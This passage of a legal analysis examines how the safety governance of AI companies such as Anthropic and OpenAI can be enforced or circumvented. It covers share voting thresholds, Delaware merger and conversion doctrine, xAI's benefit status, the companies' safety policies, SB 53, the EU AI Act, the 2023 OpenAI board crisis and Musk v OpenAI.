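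Employees might be better judges than outside investors. They know more about the models, and they lose their Class E stock, and the votes that come with it, if they go to work for a rival. But they are not financially neutral, because anyone with stock loses money when the trust delays a valuable product. On 27 November, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, bought 830,000 shares for $1.299 each under an old stock option and sold them the same day for about $75 million, based on the prices in Rao (2026), *SEC Form 4*. He still had options on more than 11 million shares, though few employees own as much. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

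### Counting to 75% and 85%

The old thresholds do not automatically carry over when a company goes public. Preferred stock normally converts into common stock at that point, so the route that required separate votes by preferred investors could not have continued unchanged. But the 75% and 85% figures are still useful for testing what a 50.1% vote could achieve.

If the Class F share counted towards an 85% threshold, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, which total 49.9 points. At a 75% threshold, they would need 24.9 points, just under half of the Class A votes.

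The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each when Anthropic filed, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a charitable fund, which implies it had around 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and that fund hold about a third of the stock as Class N, so at most two-thirds can be Class A, and the founders own roughly 15% of the Class A shares. With these shares included, the founders would have about 57% of the general vote. They would need about 40% of the other Class A votes to reach 75%, and about 65% to reach 85%.

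Low turnout could make either target harder to reach if the threshold is a percentage of all the votes that exist. If holders of 80% of the Class A votes took part, the founders' company would need 87% of the votes those holders cast to reach 85% of the total. If Class A turnout fell below 70%, the founders could not reach 85% even if everyone who voted agreed with them.

Counting Class F would also give the founders a veto over everybody else. Public investors together could cast at most 49.9% of the vote, so nobody could reach 75% or 85% against the trust without the founders' share. This would protect the trust only as long as the founders wanted to keep it.

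If the threshold counts only Class A stock, the founders would start with about 15% of the vote instead of 50.1%, and other investors could reach 75% without them. With an 85% threshold, the founders would have close to the minimum needed to block a change. They would lose that position as they gave away their stock, unless the charities that received it voted with them. Some may have to, since Rijo reports that two charities have already given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

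The S-1's front page gives Class F 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, but it does not specify how shares are counted in a vote to change the trust. A vote under the trust agreement, or a separate vote by employees, might not be one of those matters. The calculation that the founders need 70% of the public's votes therefore illustrates an 85% rule and is not a term of the listed company.

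### What 50.1% can do to a safety term

The founders can pass any ordinary stockholder resolution alone, provided enough of them agree to keep the Class F votes from splitting. They can keep choosing three directors. They could also vote to approve a board decision that breached the charter. But Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and belong to the company that holds the Class F share, so if the vote were meant to excuse them, a Delaware judge would probably disregard the Class F votes.

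If Anthropic transferred a powerful model to another company without giving the trust the advance notice it was due, the founders could pass a resolution to ratify the transfer. They would have a better argument than the holder of 51 votes who wants to excuse a release that a safety committee refused, because the trust had a right to be notified of the transfer, not to decide on it. But the trust could still remove any responsible directors it had elected.

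Changing the charter is harder, since the board has to propose the amendment. The founders' three directors are not a majority of seven, so the founders need at least one of the trust's four. With that director's vote and their own 50.1%, they could change Anthropic's stated public benefit, unless the charter requires a larger vote for that. If one of the trust's seats were vacant and the board split three to three, the founders' side might be able to propose the amendment without any trust-elected director, provided the new charter kept the chief executive's casting vote.

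The founders alone cannot take away the Class T share's right to elect directors or remove the directors it has elected. They also cannot lower a supermajority requirement in the charter by themselves, because Delaware law requires the same supermajority to lower it. Unlike Charles Tobias in *Citco*, they would need the votes of many other stockholders to reach 75%. If the requirement is in the trust agreement instead of the charter, the Delaware rule does not protect it, and the agreement's terms determine who can lower it.

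The founders' 50.1% of the general vote also lets them block new safety terms in the charter. Anthropic's rules on when a model is safe to release are in a company policy, not its charter, so the company can change them without a stockholder vote. The trust's four directors could propose adding a binding version to the charter that would take a 75% vote to remove. Adopting it would require a majority of the general vote, so the proposal would fail if the founders voted no, even if every public shareholder voted yes.

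## The view that charter protections are weaker than they look

Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1% of the vote to delete the trust's right to elect directors. Sceptics think protections like this matter less than they seem to. A majority may be able to lawfully get rid of a safety term without amending it. Most of what AI companies promise about safety is outside their charters, and the people who hold a formal power may be unable to use it.

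### Merging the charter away

Suppose the company with 100 votes is a Delaware corporation whose board sides with the holder of 51. The board sets up an empty subsidiary with the same charter minus the safety clause, then proposes to merge the company into it. Shareholders would get one new share for each old one, and the business would keep its staff, models and name. Deleting the clause by amendment would have taken 75 votes, but under the merger section of the Delaware Code, a merger approved by the board needs only 51 unless the charter requires more.

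This works because Delaware judges treat each section of the corporation statute as a separate route with its own requirements, a doctrine called independent legal significance. Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, illustrates the doctrine with two cases. In 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not amend its charter to cancel dividends it already owed on its preferred stock. Four years later the court let another company cancel such dividends through a merger.

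The leading modern case came out of Time's takeover of Warner in 1989. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned to acquire the rest by merging a subsidiary into Warner. BHC held all of Warner's Series B preferred stock, which the merger would replace with preferred stock in Time. Warner's charter required the consent of two-thirds of the Series B stock to "amend, alter or repeal" any provision in a way that harmed that stock. For the hearing, Warner accepted that the swap would leave BHC worse off.

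Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, held that BHC had no vote because the merger itself would convert its stock, and the later change to Warner's charter would only bring the document up to date. Allen also noted that the drafters had addressed mergers elsewhere in the charter, giving the Series B holders a vote on certain kinds but not on this one.

Nine years later Avatex, a company in financial trouble, lost a similar case because its charter explicitly mentioned mergers. Any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" of the charter needed a two-thirds vote of one series of preferred stock. On 13 April 1998 Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava, and the next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. The preferred stockholders would lose their special rights and receive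 about 73% of the new common stock.

Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, held that those words gave the series a vote on the merger, because the merger would leave the old charter without legal effect, which amounted to repealing it. Another series of Avatex preferred stock had a two-thirds vote on any attempt to "amend, alter, repeal or waive" the charter. Veasey explained that a clause worded like that gives its holders no vote on a merger. A founder who worried only about amendments and waivers might have thought the second clause was enough.

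Judges also apply this rule to supermajority provisions. In 1999 United Parcel Service (UPS) reorganised through a merger that in effect gave it a new charter. Its old charter required a supermajority of all the stock to amend or delete one article. According to Fioravanti, the Court of Chancery held that the requirement did not apply because it did not mention mergers. The court had decided in 1992 that adding only "or otherwise" after "by amendment" was not enough to cover mergers.

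Even good wording does not stop a majority from using a power that the charter already gives it. In a 2012 Delaware case, the charter of Mary's Gone Crackers, a food company, let the Series B stockholders block any "amendment, alteration, repeal or waiver" of the charter, by merger or otherwise. Another clause allowed the preferred stock to be converted into common stock, which ended the Series B veto. The court held that the conversion used an existing right rather than altering one. The founders of an AI company therefore need to check every clause that lets somebody convert, redeem or surrender the special share.

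Delaware law gives the holder of a special share a separate class vote on amendments that would harm it, but that vote does not apply to mergers. If a safety trust relied on that vote alone, a merger could convert its share into cash or ordinary stock without the trust's consent.

However, stockholders cannot start a merger without the board. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can both choose directors who would refuse to propose one. A merger is a greater danger to a safety committee that can veto releases but has no say in who sits on the board.

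This would be harder in an English company with 51% support. A scheme of arrangement, the usual way to impose such a reorganisation on all members, needs approval from a judge and from 75% by value of those voting in each class. But the directors might instead sell the business to a new company with no safety clause. The model articles let them do this without a members' vote, although they would still have to act in the company's interest.

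### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can also convert itself into a corporation of another state. Until 2022 the holders of every share, including non-voting shares, had to approve the conversion, so a company with many stockholders had little practical chance of converting. The legislature then lowered the requirement to a majority of the outstanding voting stock.

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed such a move in 2024. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, controlled about 49% of the votes. The charter required two-thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles, or to adopt anything inconsistent with them. Everyone agreed that the proposed Nevada charter was inconsistent with some of those articles. Fioravanti nevertheless held that a simple majority could approve the conversion, because the two-thirds clause did not mention conversions or similar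 transactions. Drafters had been on notice since *Warner* and *Avatex*, decades earlier, that they needed to mention such transactions explicitly if they wanted a clause to cover them.

Lawmakers protected some older companies when they lowered the threshold. If a company incorporated before August 2022 and its charter restricts mergers, the same restriction normally applies to conversions. That should help Anthropic, which dates from 2021, to the extent that its charter restricts mergers. A newer company's charter has to mention conversions explicitly to restrict them.

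A stockholder can argue that a move to another state is unfair even if the vote was valid, but the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) made that argument harder to win. Tripadvisor and its parent company, both controlled by Gregory Maffei, planned to move to Nevada. Managers had told the directors that they might be better protected there from personal liability. Assuming that Maffei and the parent voted all their shares in favour, only 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority stockholders and 30.4% of the parent's supported the move.

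The trial judge, Laster, had allowed a challenge under Delaware's strictest test, which requires defendants to prove that a transaction was entirely fair. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and applied the business judgment rule. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) explains that nobody had alleged the directors would escape any existing or threatened lawsuit.

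The timing of a move therefore matters. If directors released a model without the required consent and moved the company to Nevada after an investor threatened to sue, *Maffei* might not protect them. The law firm Morris James describes a later case in which the Court of Chancery let a stockholder challenge a deal that waived fiduciary duties in the surviving company. The judge considered whether the waiver covered past conduct or only future conduct, how far any claim had progressed, and how much of the duty of loyalty remained.

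### New votes and new veto-holders

A board can also leave the safety clause alone and issue new shares to change who controls the vote on it. In the 100-vote company, the holder of 51 votes would need 96 more to reach 75% alone (147 out of 196). That would take 96 new shares with one vote each, but only ten if the charter lets the board create shares with ten votes each.

Delaware judges look closely at new share sales that affect control, but they sometimes allow them. UIP, a property company, had two equal stockholders who could not agree on a board, and one asked a court to appoint a custodian. The directors then sold a one-third stake to a senior employee, which broke the deadlock and removed the grounds for a custodian. In *Coster v UIP* (2023) the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale, accepting that the directors had acted in good faith to protect the business from a real threat.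 An AI company that needs money for computing power could probably offer an equally respectable reason for issuing shares.

It may be simpler to replace the people who hold the veto. If the board appoints the safety committee, the holder of 51 votes can elect a new board, which can appoint a new committee, which can consent to the release. Nobody has broken the charter, so the holder has nothing to ratify. To challenge the release, an investor would have to persuade a judge that the directors had acted disloyally in choosing the committee.

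### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's company xAI gave up its public-benefit status, and no one has reported that it used any of these routes to do so. X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

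MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on a CNBC report about state filings, says xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in May 2024, when Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. LASST, a nonprofit legal group that examined xAI's filings, says they contradicted what the company had told at least one court and the public. LASST concludes that organising as a PBC is not a robust way to make AI safe.

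Nevada protects benefit corporation status better than Delaware does, and restricts several workarounds that Delaware leaves open. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, a benefit corporation can end its status only with two-thirds of the votes in every class and series, including shares that normally have no vote. The same requirement applies to a merger or conversion that would end the status, and to a sale of substantially all the company's property outside the ordinary course of business.

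If xAI followed the statute, holders of at least two-thirds of every class agreed to drop the commitment. The high threshold did not prevent this because too few shareholders wanted to keep the status. xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and by February 2026 it had become a subsidiary of SpaceX, as Fortune (2026) reports.

The case is good evidence against relying on benefit status alone, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because Nevada's benefit status gave no outside body a veto or a right to appoint directors.

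### Wording that closes the routes

Founders can deal with most of these problems when they draft the charter. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, in *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada*, suggest applying a supermajority requirement to any amendment or repeal "whether effected through a merger, consolidation, conversion, or otherwise." For a safety term, the charter should also:

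- require the safety body's own consent to any change, since new shares can dilute a percentage but not a named body's veto
- apply the same requirement to waivers, ratification, legal settlements, and any sale or exclusive licence of the company's main models
- prevent the board from issuing shares that vote on directors or on the safety term unless the safety body agrees
- give members of the safety body fixed terms, limit the grounds for removing them, and let somebody other than the board choose their successors
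- require any company that takes over the business to adopt the same terms first

OpenAI's Class N approvals already cover part of this list, including most new shares with a vote on directors.

If the drafters miss a route around a protection, investors may still be able to challenge its use as unfair. Weinstein and colleagues note that the Trade Desk ruling decided only which vote the law required and left fairness claims for later. After *Maffei*, though, such a claim is not a reliable substitute for adding six words to the charter.

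Good drafting largely answers the sceptics' first argument. But it cannot protect a term that the safety body agrees to give up, and closing every route around the protection also makes an honest mistake harder to correct.

### Promises outside the charter

Better wording does not protect promises that the founders never put in the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their detailed rules on testing and releasing models in company policies.

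Anthropic's main safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Under its governance rules, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto a change, and stockholders do not vote on it.

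Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. From October 2024, a note in the policy made an exception under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be correct, but the company made the change without a stockholder vote, seven weeks before the trust's appointees first held a majority of the board.

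OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and the board can reverse a decision, but stockholders again do not vote.

That version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

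The OpenAI Charter, which dates from April 2018, is a page of principles on the company's website. It has no amendment procedure, and shareholders have no right to enforce it. The conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025 give its principles some indirect force, so if OpenAI abandoned those principles, a state official would have a better basis for objecting than an investor would.

Wording can also change in documents that few people read. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in the nonprofit's annual tax filings. The filings for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", and earlier ones referred to building safe AI. The filing for 2024, which appeared in November 2025, mentioned only ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve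 the same goal".

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions safety. His argument has some merit even though the mission-only rule still governs the Group's safety decisions, because directors can dispute what the mission requires.

Majority ratification is hardly an issue when a board breaks one of its own policies, because the board could have changed the policy itself at any time and does not need shareholders to excuse the breach.

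Companies have a good reason to keep technical rules out of their charters. A test that was useful in 2023 may be worthless now, and a company should not need the approval of 75% of its stockholders to replace it. But a charter could leave the technical details to a safety policy and require the company to keep one, publish every change to it, and obtain the safety body's consent to any change that weakens it.

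### What public law adds

Another reply to the sceptics is that the law now requires some developers to have safety policies and follow them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

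Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights from theft and responds to serious incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

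So the difference between breaking a rule and changing it matters again. The California legislature took much the same approach as the judges in *Hampson*, who held that shareholders had to follow an article until they changed it. A lab that ignores its framework for one urgent release breaks the law. If it weakens the framework first, it may comply, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, a deadline that can fall after the model is public.

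SB 53 also does not directly require Anthropic to keep promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

An early dispute showed how much can depend on wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

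The EU AI Act goes further. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The requirement to write a safety framework comes from the EU's code of practice rather than the act itself. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories must write a safety and security framework, keep it up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They also agree not to release a model unless they have found its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. A company that does not sign still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way, so weakening its own policy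 does not remove the duty to reduce risk.

Shareholders cannot ratify a breach of SB 53 or the AI Act, even unanimously, because they can give up only the company's own claims, and the duties under these laws are owed to the public authorities. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty however shareholders vote. Shareholders also cannot authorise a breach in advance, because a company's charter gives it no power to break the law.

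The directors may also be personally liable. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, stockholders claimed that the company's directors had tolerated breaches of safety law. The Court of Chancery explained in 2011 that Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so directors cannot break safety rules because they expect it to be profitable. The usual charter clause shielding directors from damages would not protect those who knowingly broke the rules.

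SB 53 is weak because its penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a lawsuit might also damage its reputation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Governments can also repeal these laws or decline to enforce them, and a supermajority provision in a company's charter can't prevent that.

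### Five days in November 2023

Even a well-drafted power that the law supports can fail if the people who hold it cannot withstand the reaction when they use it. The usual example is Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the last four, the smallest possible majority, removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and neither it nor any other investor could vote on the decision.

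The pressure came from people with no vote. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

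The board could legally have held out. Three of the four remaining directors had not publicly changed sides, and no shareholder could remove them. But if nearly everyone had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

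The directors did get concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the firm had concluded that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

This is strong evidence that a legal majority can lose to employees who can leave together, especially when a rich company is ready to hire them. It is weaker evidence about a veto over a dangerous model, because the board was not asking anyone to delay a particular model. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so safety may have been part of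 the background.

The board also made the task harder by giving staff little explanation and acting without first securing support from Microsoft or senior managers. A safety committee that refuses one release can publish test results, propose a later date and leave the chief executive in place. Employees might accept such a refusal much more readily than the sudden loss of a popular leader. Some might even threaten to resign if managers overruled the committee.

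One case cannot show how often formal powers fail. The failed dismissal was widely reported, but a board that quietly persuades a chief executive to delay a model may never make the news. The case does suggest that a safety body should find out in advance which employees, investors and suppliers the company cannot do without, and whether they would support a refusal.

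## Who can go to court over a breach

OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision in 2023 without going to court. A small shareholder has much less leverage. In the 100-vote company, an investor with 5 votes who objects to the release has to go to court. Whether a court will hear the case depends on the kind of claim, and sometimes on when the investor bought the shares and how many they own.

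### Three claims for an English shareholder

The simplest option is a personal claim on the articles. Section 33 of the *Companies Act 2006* binds a company and its members to the constitution as if each had promised to follow it. If the company breaches an obligation it owes to a member, the member can sue in their own name, without a judge's permission.

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any money. *Restating the Scope of the Derivative Action* (1985) describes the shareholder who brings one as acting "in reality for the company". Under sections 260 to 264 of the Act, the claim must arise from a director's negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust, and the shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue it. The judge must refuse if the company validly authorised the conduct beforehand or has ratified it since, or if a director trying to promote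 the company's success would not pursue the claim. Otherwise the judge considers matters such as the shareholder's good faith and the views of members who have no personal interest in the dispute.

The third option is an unfair-prejudice petition under section 994, in which a member complains that the company's affairs are being run in a way that unfairly harms the interests of its members, or of some of them including the petitioner.

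The personal claim fits the special-majority exception best. The members in *Edwards* complained about what the union itself had done, so the union was the natural defendant. In a derivative claim, the company would seek compensation from its directors. The holder of 51 votes could then produce a resolution forgiving the directors and ask the judge to refuse permission for the claim. The investor could reply that 51 votes cannot ratify this breach, but the holder has the better argument on the directors' liability.

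The personal claim also has a weakness, because scholars disagree about whether a safety clause gives each member a right of their own. Founders can avoid most of that dispute by stating in the articles that any member may enforce the clause.

Ratification does not automatically defeat an unfair-prejudice petition. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999) Lord Hoffmann said that unfairness usually involves a breach of the terms on which the members agreed to run the company, and a safety clause in the articles is one of those terms. Prejudice is harder to show, since a release that breaches the clause may raise the share price, in which case investors have lost no money. A safety trust with one share would have a stronger case than an ordinary investor, because it holds the share only to exercise the rights that the company ignored.

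If the petition succeeds, section 996 lets the judge make almost any order, including one that forbids the company from changing its articles without the court's permission. But judges usually order the majority to buy the petitioner's shares at a fair price. That buyout would remove the investor, who is one of the few people able to enforce the clause.

Cost may matter as much as legal fit in choosing between a derivative claim and a personal one. The loser of an English case normally pays much of the winner's costs. A judge can order the company to cover a derivative claimant's costs because the claim is for the company's benefit, but an investor with a personal claim usually bears the risk alone.

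### Direct and derivative suits in Delaware

Delaware judges separate the two kinds of suit with a test from *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004). They ask who suffered the alleged harm and who would receive the benefit of a remedy. The suit is derivative if the answer is the company, and direct if it is the stockholders individually. The stockholders in *Tooley* complained that a 22-day delay in a merger had deprived them of the use of their money. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this claim did not belong to the company, but that the stockholders had no contractual right to payment on the earlier date.

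If a charter allows a release only with 75 votes and the board never holds the vote, the stockholders have lost a vote they were entitled to. That loss is a standard ground for a direct suit, and this case is the closest match to the English exception. If the charter instead requires a committee's consent, the company's lawyers will argue that any harm fell on the company.

In *Grimes v Donald* (1996), a stockholder claimed that a board had given away its powers in an employment agreement with its chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court treated the claim as direct because the stockholder wanted only a ruling that the agreement was invalid, not money for the company, but it rejected the claim on the merits. An investor in an AI company would therefore have a stronger case for suing directly if they asked only for an order against the release, or a ruling that it was improper, and not for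 damages.

A derivative suit is harder to start. In Delaware, the stockholder must have owned shares when the wrong happened and must keep them during the case. The stockholder must also first ask the board to sue, unless at least half of the directors (four on a board of seven) could not consider the request impartially. English law has no rule about when the claimant bought the shares, so someone who buys them the day after a release can bring a derivative claim over it in England, but not in Delaware.

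### What it costs to sue over the balancing duty

Under Section 367 of the *General Corporation Law*, plaintiffs in any direct or derivative suit to enforce a PBC's balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares when they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. The $2 million threshold is lower when the company is worth more than $100 million.

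OpenAI has not listed yet, so plaintiffs would need to own 2% of it, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in December. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough to sue alone, but most employees could meet the requirement only by joining with large investors. If OpenAI listed at the same valuation, $2 million of stock would be enough. That is about 0.00016% of the company, or 1/12,500 of the stake plaintiffs would need today.

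Anthropic's offering has already reduced the stake an investor needs to sue. At the offering price of $83, an investor needs 24,097 of the roughly 17 billion shares, worth about $2 million. Without a listing, the investor would have needed 2% of the shares, worth about $28 billion at that price.

So a stock market listing makes this suit much easier to bring, although it makes a safety term harder to defend in other ways. Investors who think the board is too cautious can also sue more easily. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) warned that under OpenAI's earlier plan only shareholders would be able to sue over the balance, and that they have strong financial reasons to favor returns. Either kind of investor would have trouble winning, because the duty leaves directors so much discretion.

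The minimum shareholding applies only to suits over the balancing duty. An investor who claims that the board broke a consent clause in the charter can sue with one share.

### Charities and the attorney general

Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that year, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because an attorney general cannot practically police every charity alone. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public but did not think a few trustees posed that danger.

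According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a California statute lists who may sue over a deal in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. The Attorney General can sue alone. The charity itself, a member, a director, an officer, or a "relator" (a private person whom the Attorney General has allowed to bring the claim) can also sue if the Attorney General is a party to the case.

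Under that list, a single OpenAI Foundation director could challenge such a deal after losing the board vote. A dissenting director may well be the most useful claimant, because they will have seen the papers and heard the discussion. An attorney general may not learn of the problem for months, or may already have agreed not to object, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

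### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises as a donor. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He later expanded the complaint to twenty-six claims, adding his company xAI and former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant.

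Musk asked for an order to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails about OpenAI's nonprofit aims, and she called the chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up". But she accepted that the public would suffer irreparable harm if its money funded a nonprofit's conversion, and she offered an early trial.

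In the same ruling, the judge let Musk bring the charitable trust claim as a "settlor", a person who creates a trust by giving property to it. But the judge dismissed the claim that OpenAI's directors had dealt in their own interest, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of the nonprofit. They had asked California's Attorney General to make them relators and had received no answer.

OpenAI (2025) tried again in October to end the case, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. The judge disagreed in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying partly on a 2005 California case. In that case, a donor had paid for a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery, and the court let the donor sue when the university failed to appoint someone qualified.

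OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given the money through other organisations, including donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors put into them. The judge thought that if giving through an intermediary defeated a donor's claim, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce. Whether Musk had attached conditions to the gifts was a question for the trial.

By April 2026, only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained for trial. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury's verdict would only advise the judge. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

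On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors considered only the time limits, not whether OpenAI had breached a trust, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, though the judge suggested that it would be difficult to win.

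The rulings on standing are encouraging for donors, but they come from one trial judge, so they do not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit could reject them. The time limit is a more practical concern. Musk had three years to sue, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021. A new breach ought to start a new period. If the Foundation gave up its Class N shares in 2027, a donor who had attached suitable conditions to a gift could sue over that decision, even though it is too late to sue over what happened in 2019.

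The case also shows why a judge might prefer to leave charities to the attorney general, since a donor with a valid complaint can also want to weaken a rival. Musk ran a competitor, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. The judge said the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees have to pursue a stated purpose rather than serve particular beneficiaries. Delaware permits such trusts for non-charitable purposes, but somebody has to be able to hold the trustees to the terms. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement gave the right to enforce those terms to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough share of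 the company for long enough.

An English lab would struggle to copy the design. Since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), English judges have generally refused to uphold a non-charitable trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce it.

Critics object that Anthropic gave the right to sue to the people the trust is supposed to restrain. The trust's purpose is for the company to combine profit with its mission, so investors could accuse the trustees of ignoring profit if directors the trustees elected held back a lucrative model. Delaware's attorney general might claim a role by arguing that benefiting humanity is a charitable purpose, but the reference to profit makes that argument difficult.

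The defence is that stockholders can sue trustees for breaking the trust's terms but cannot run the trust themselves. Trustees who consider both profit and the mission and then choose caution have not broken those terms. The company is also unlikely to sue strict trustees, since its board would have to authorise the lawsuit and the trust elects most of the board.

This defence is fairly convincing when the trustees are strict, but much less so when they are lax. In 2026 the trust went without its board majority for months because the trustees had not filled a vacancy. If that was a breach, the directors would have had to sue people who could remove four of them, and most investors had no financial reason to care. Anthropic could fix this by giving the same right to enforce the trust to an outside body that owns no stock, such as a university or a public-interest group.

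### What a court can order

A shareholder should go to court before the release if possible. An English judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction mainly considers whether there is a serious issue to try, whether damages would be an adequate remedy later, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Damages cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights, which helps the shareholder's case.

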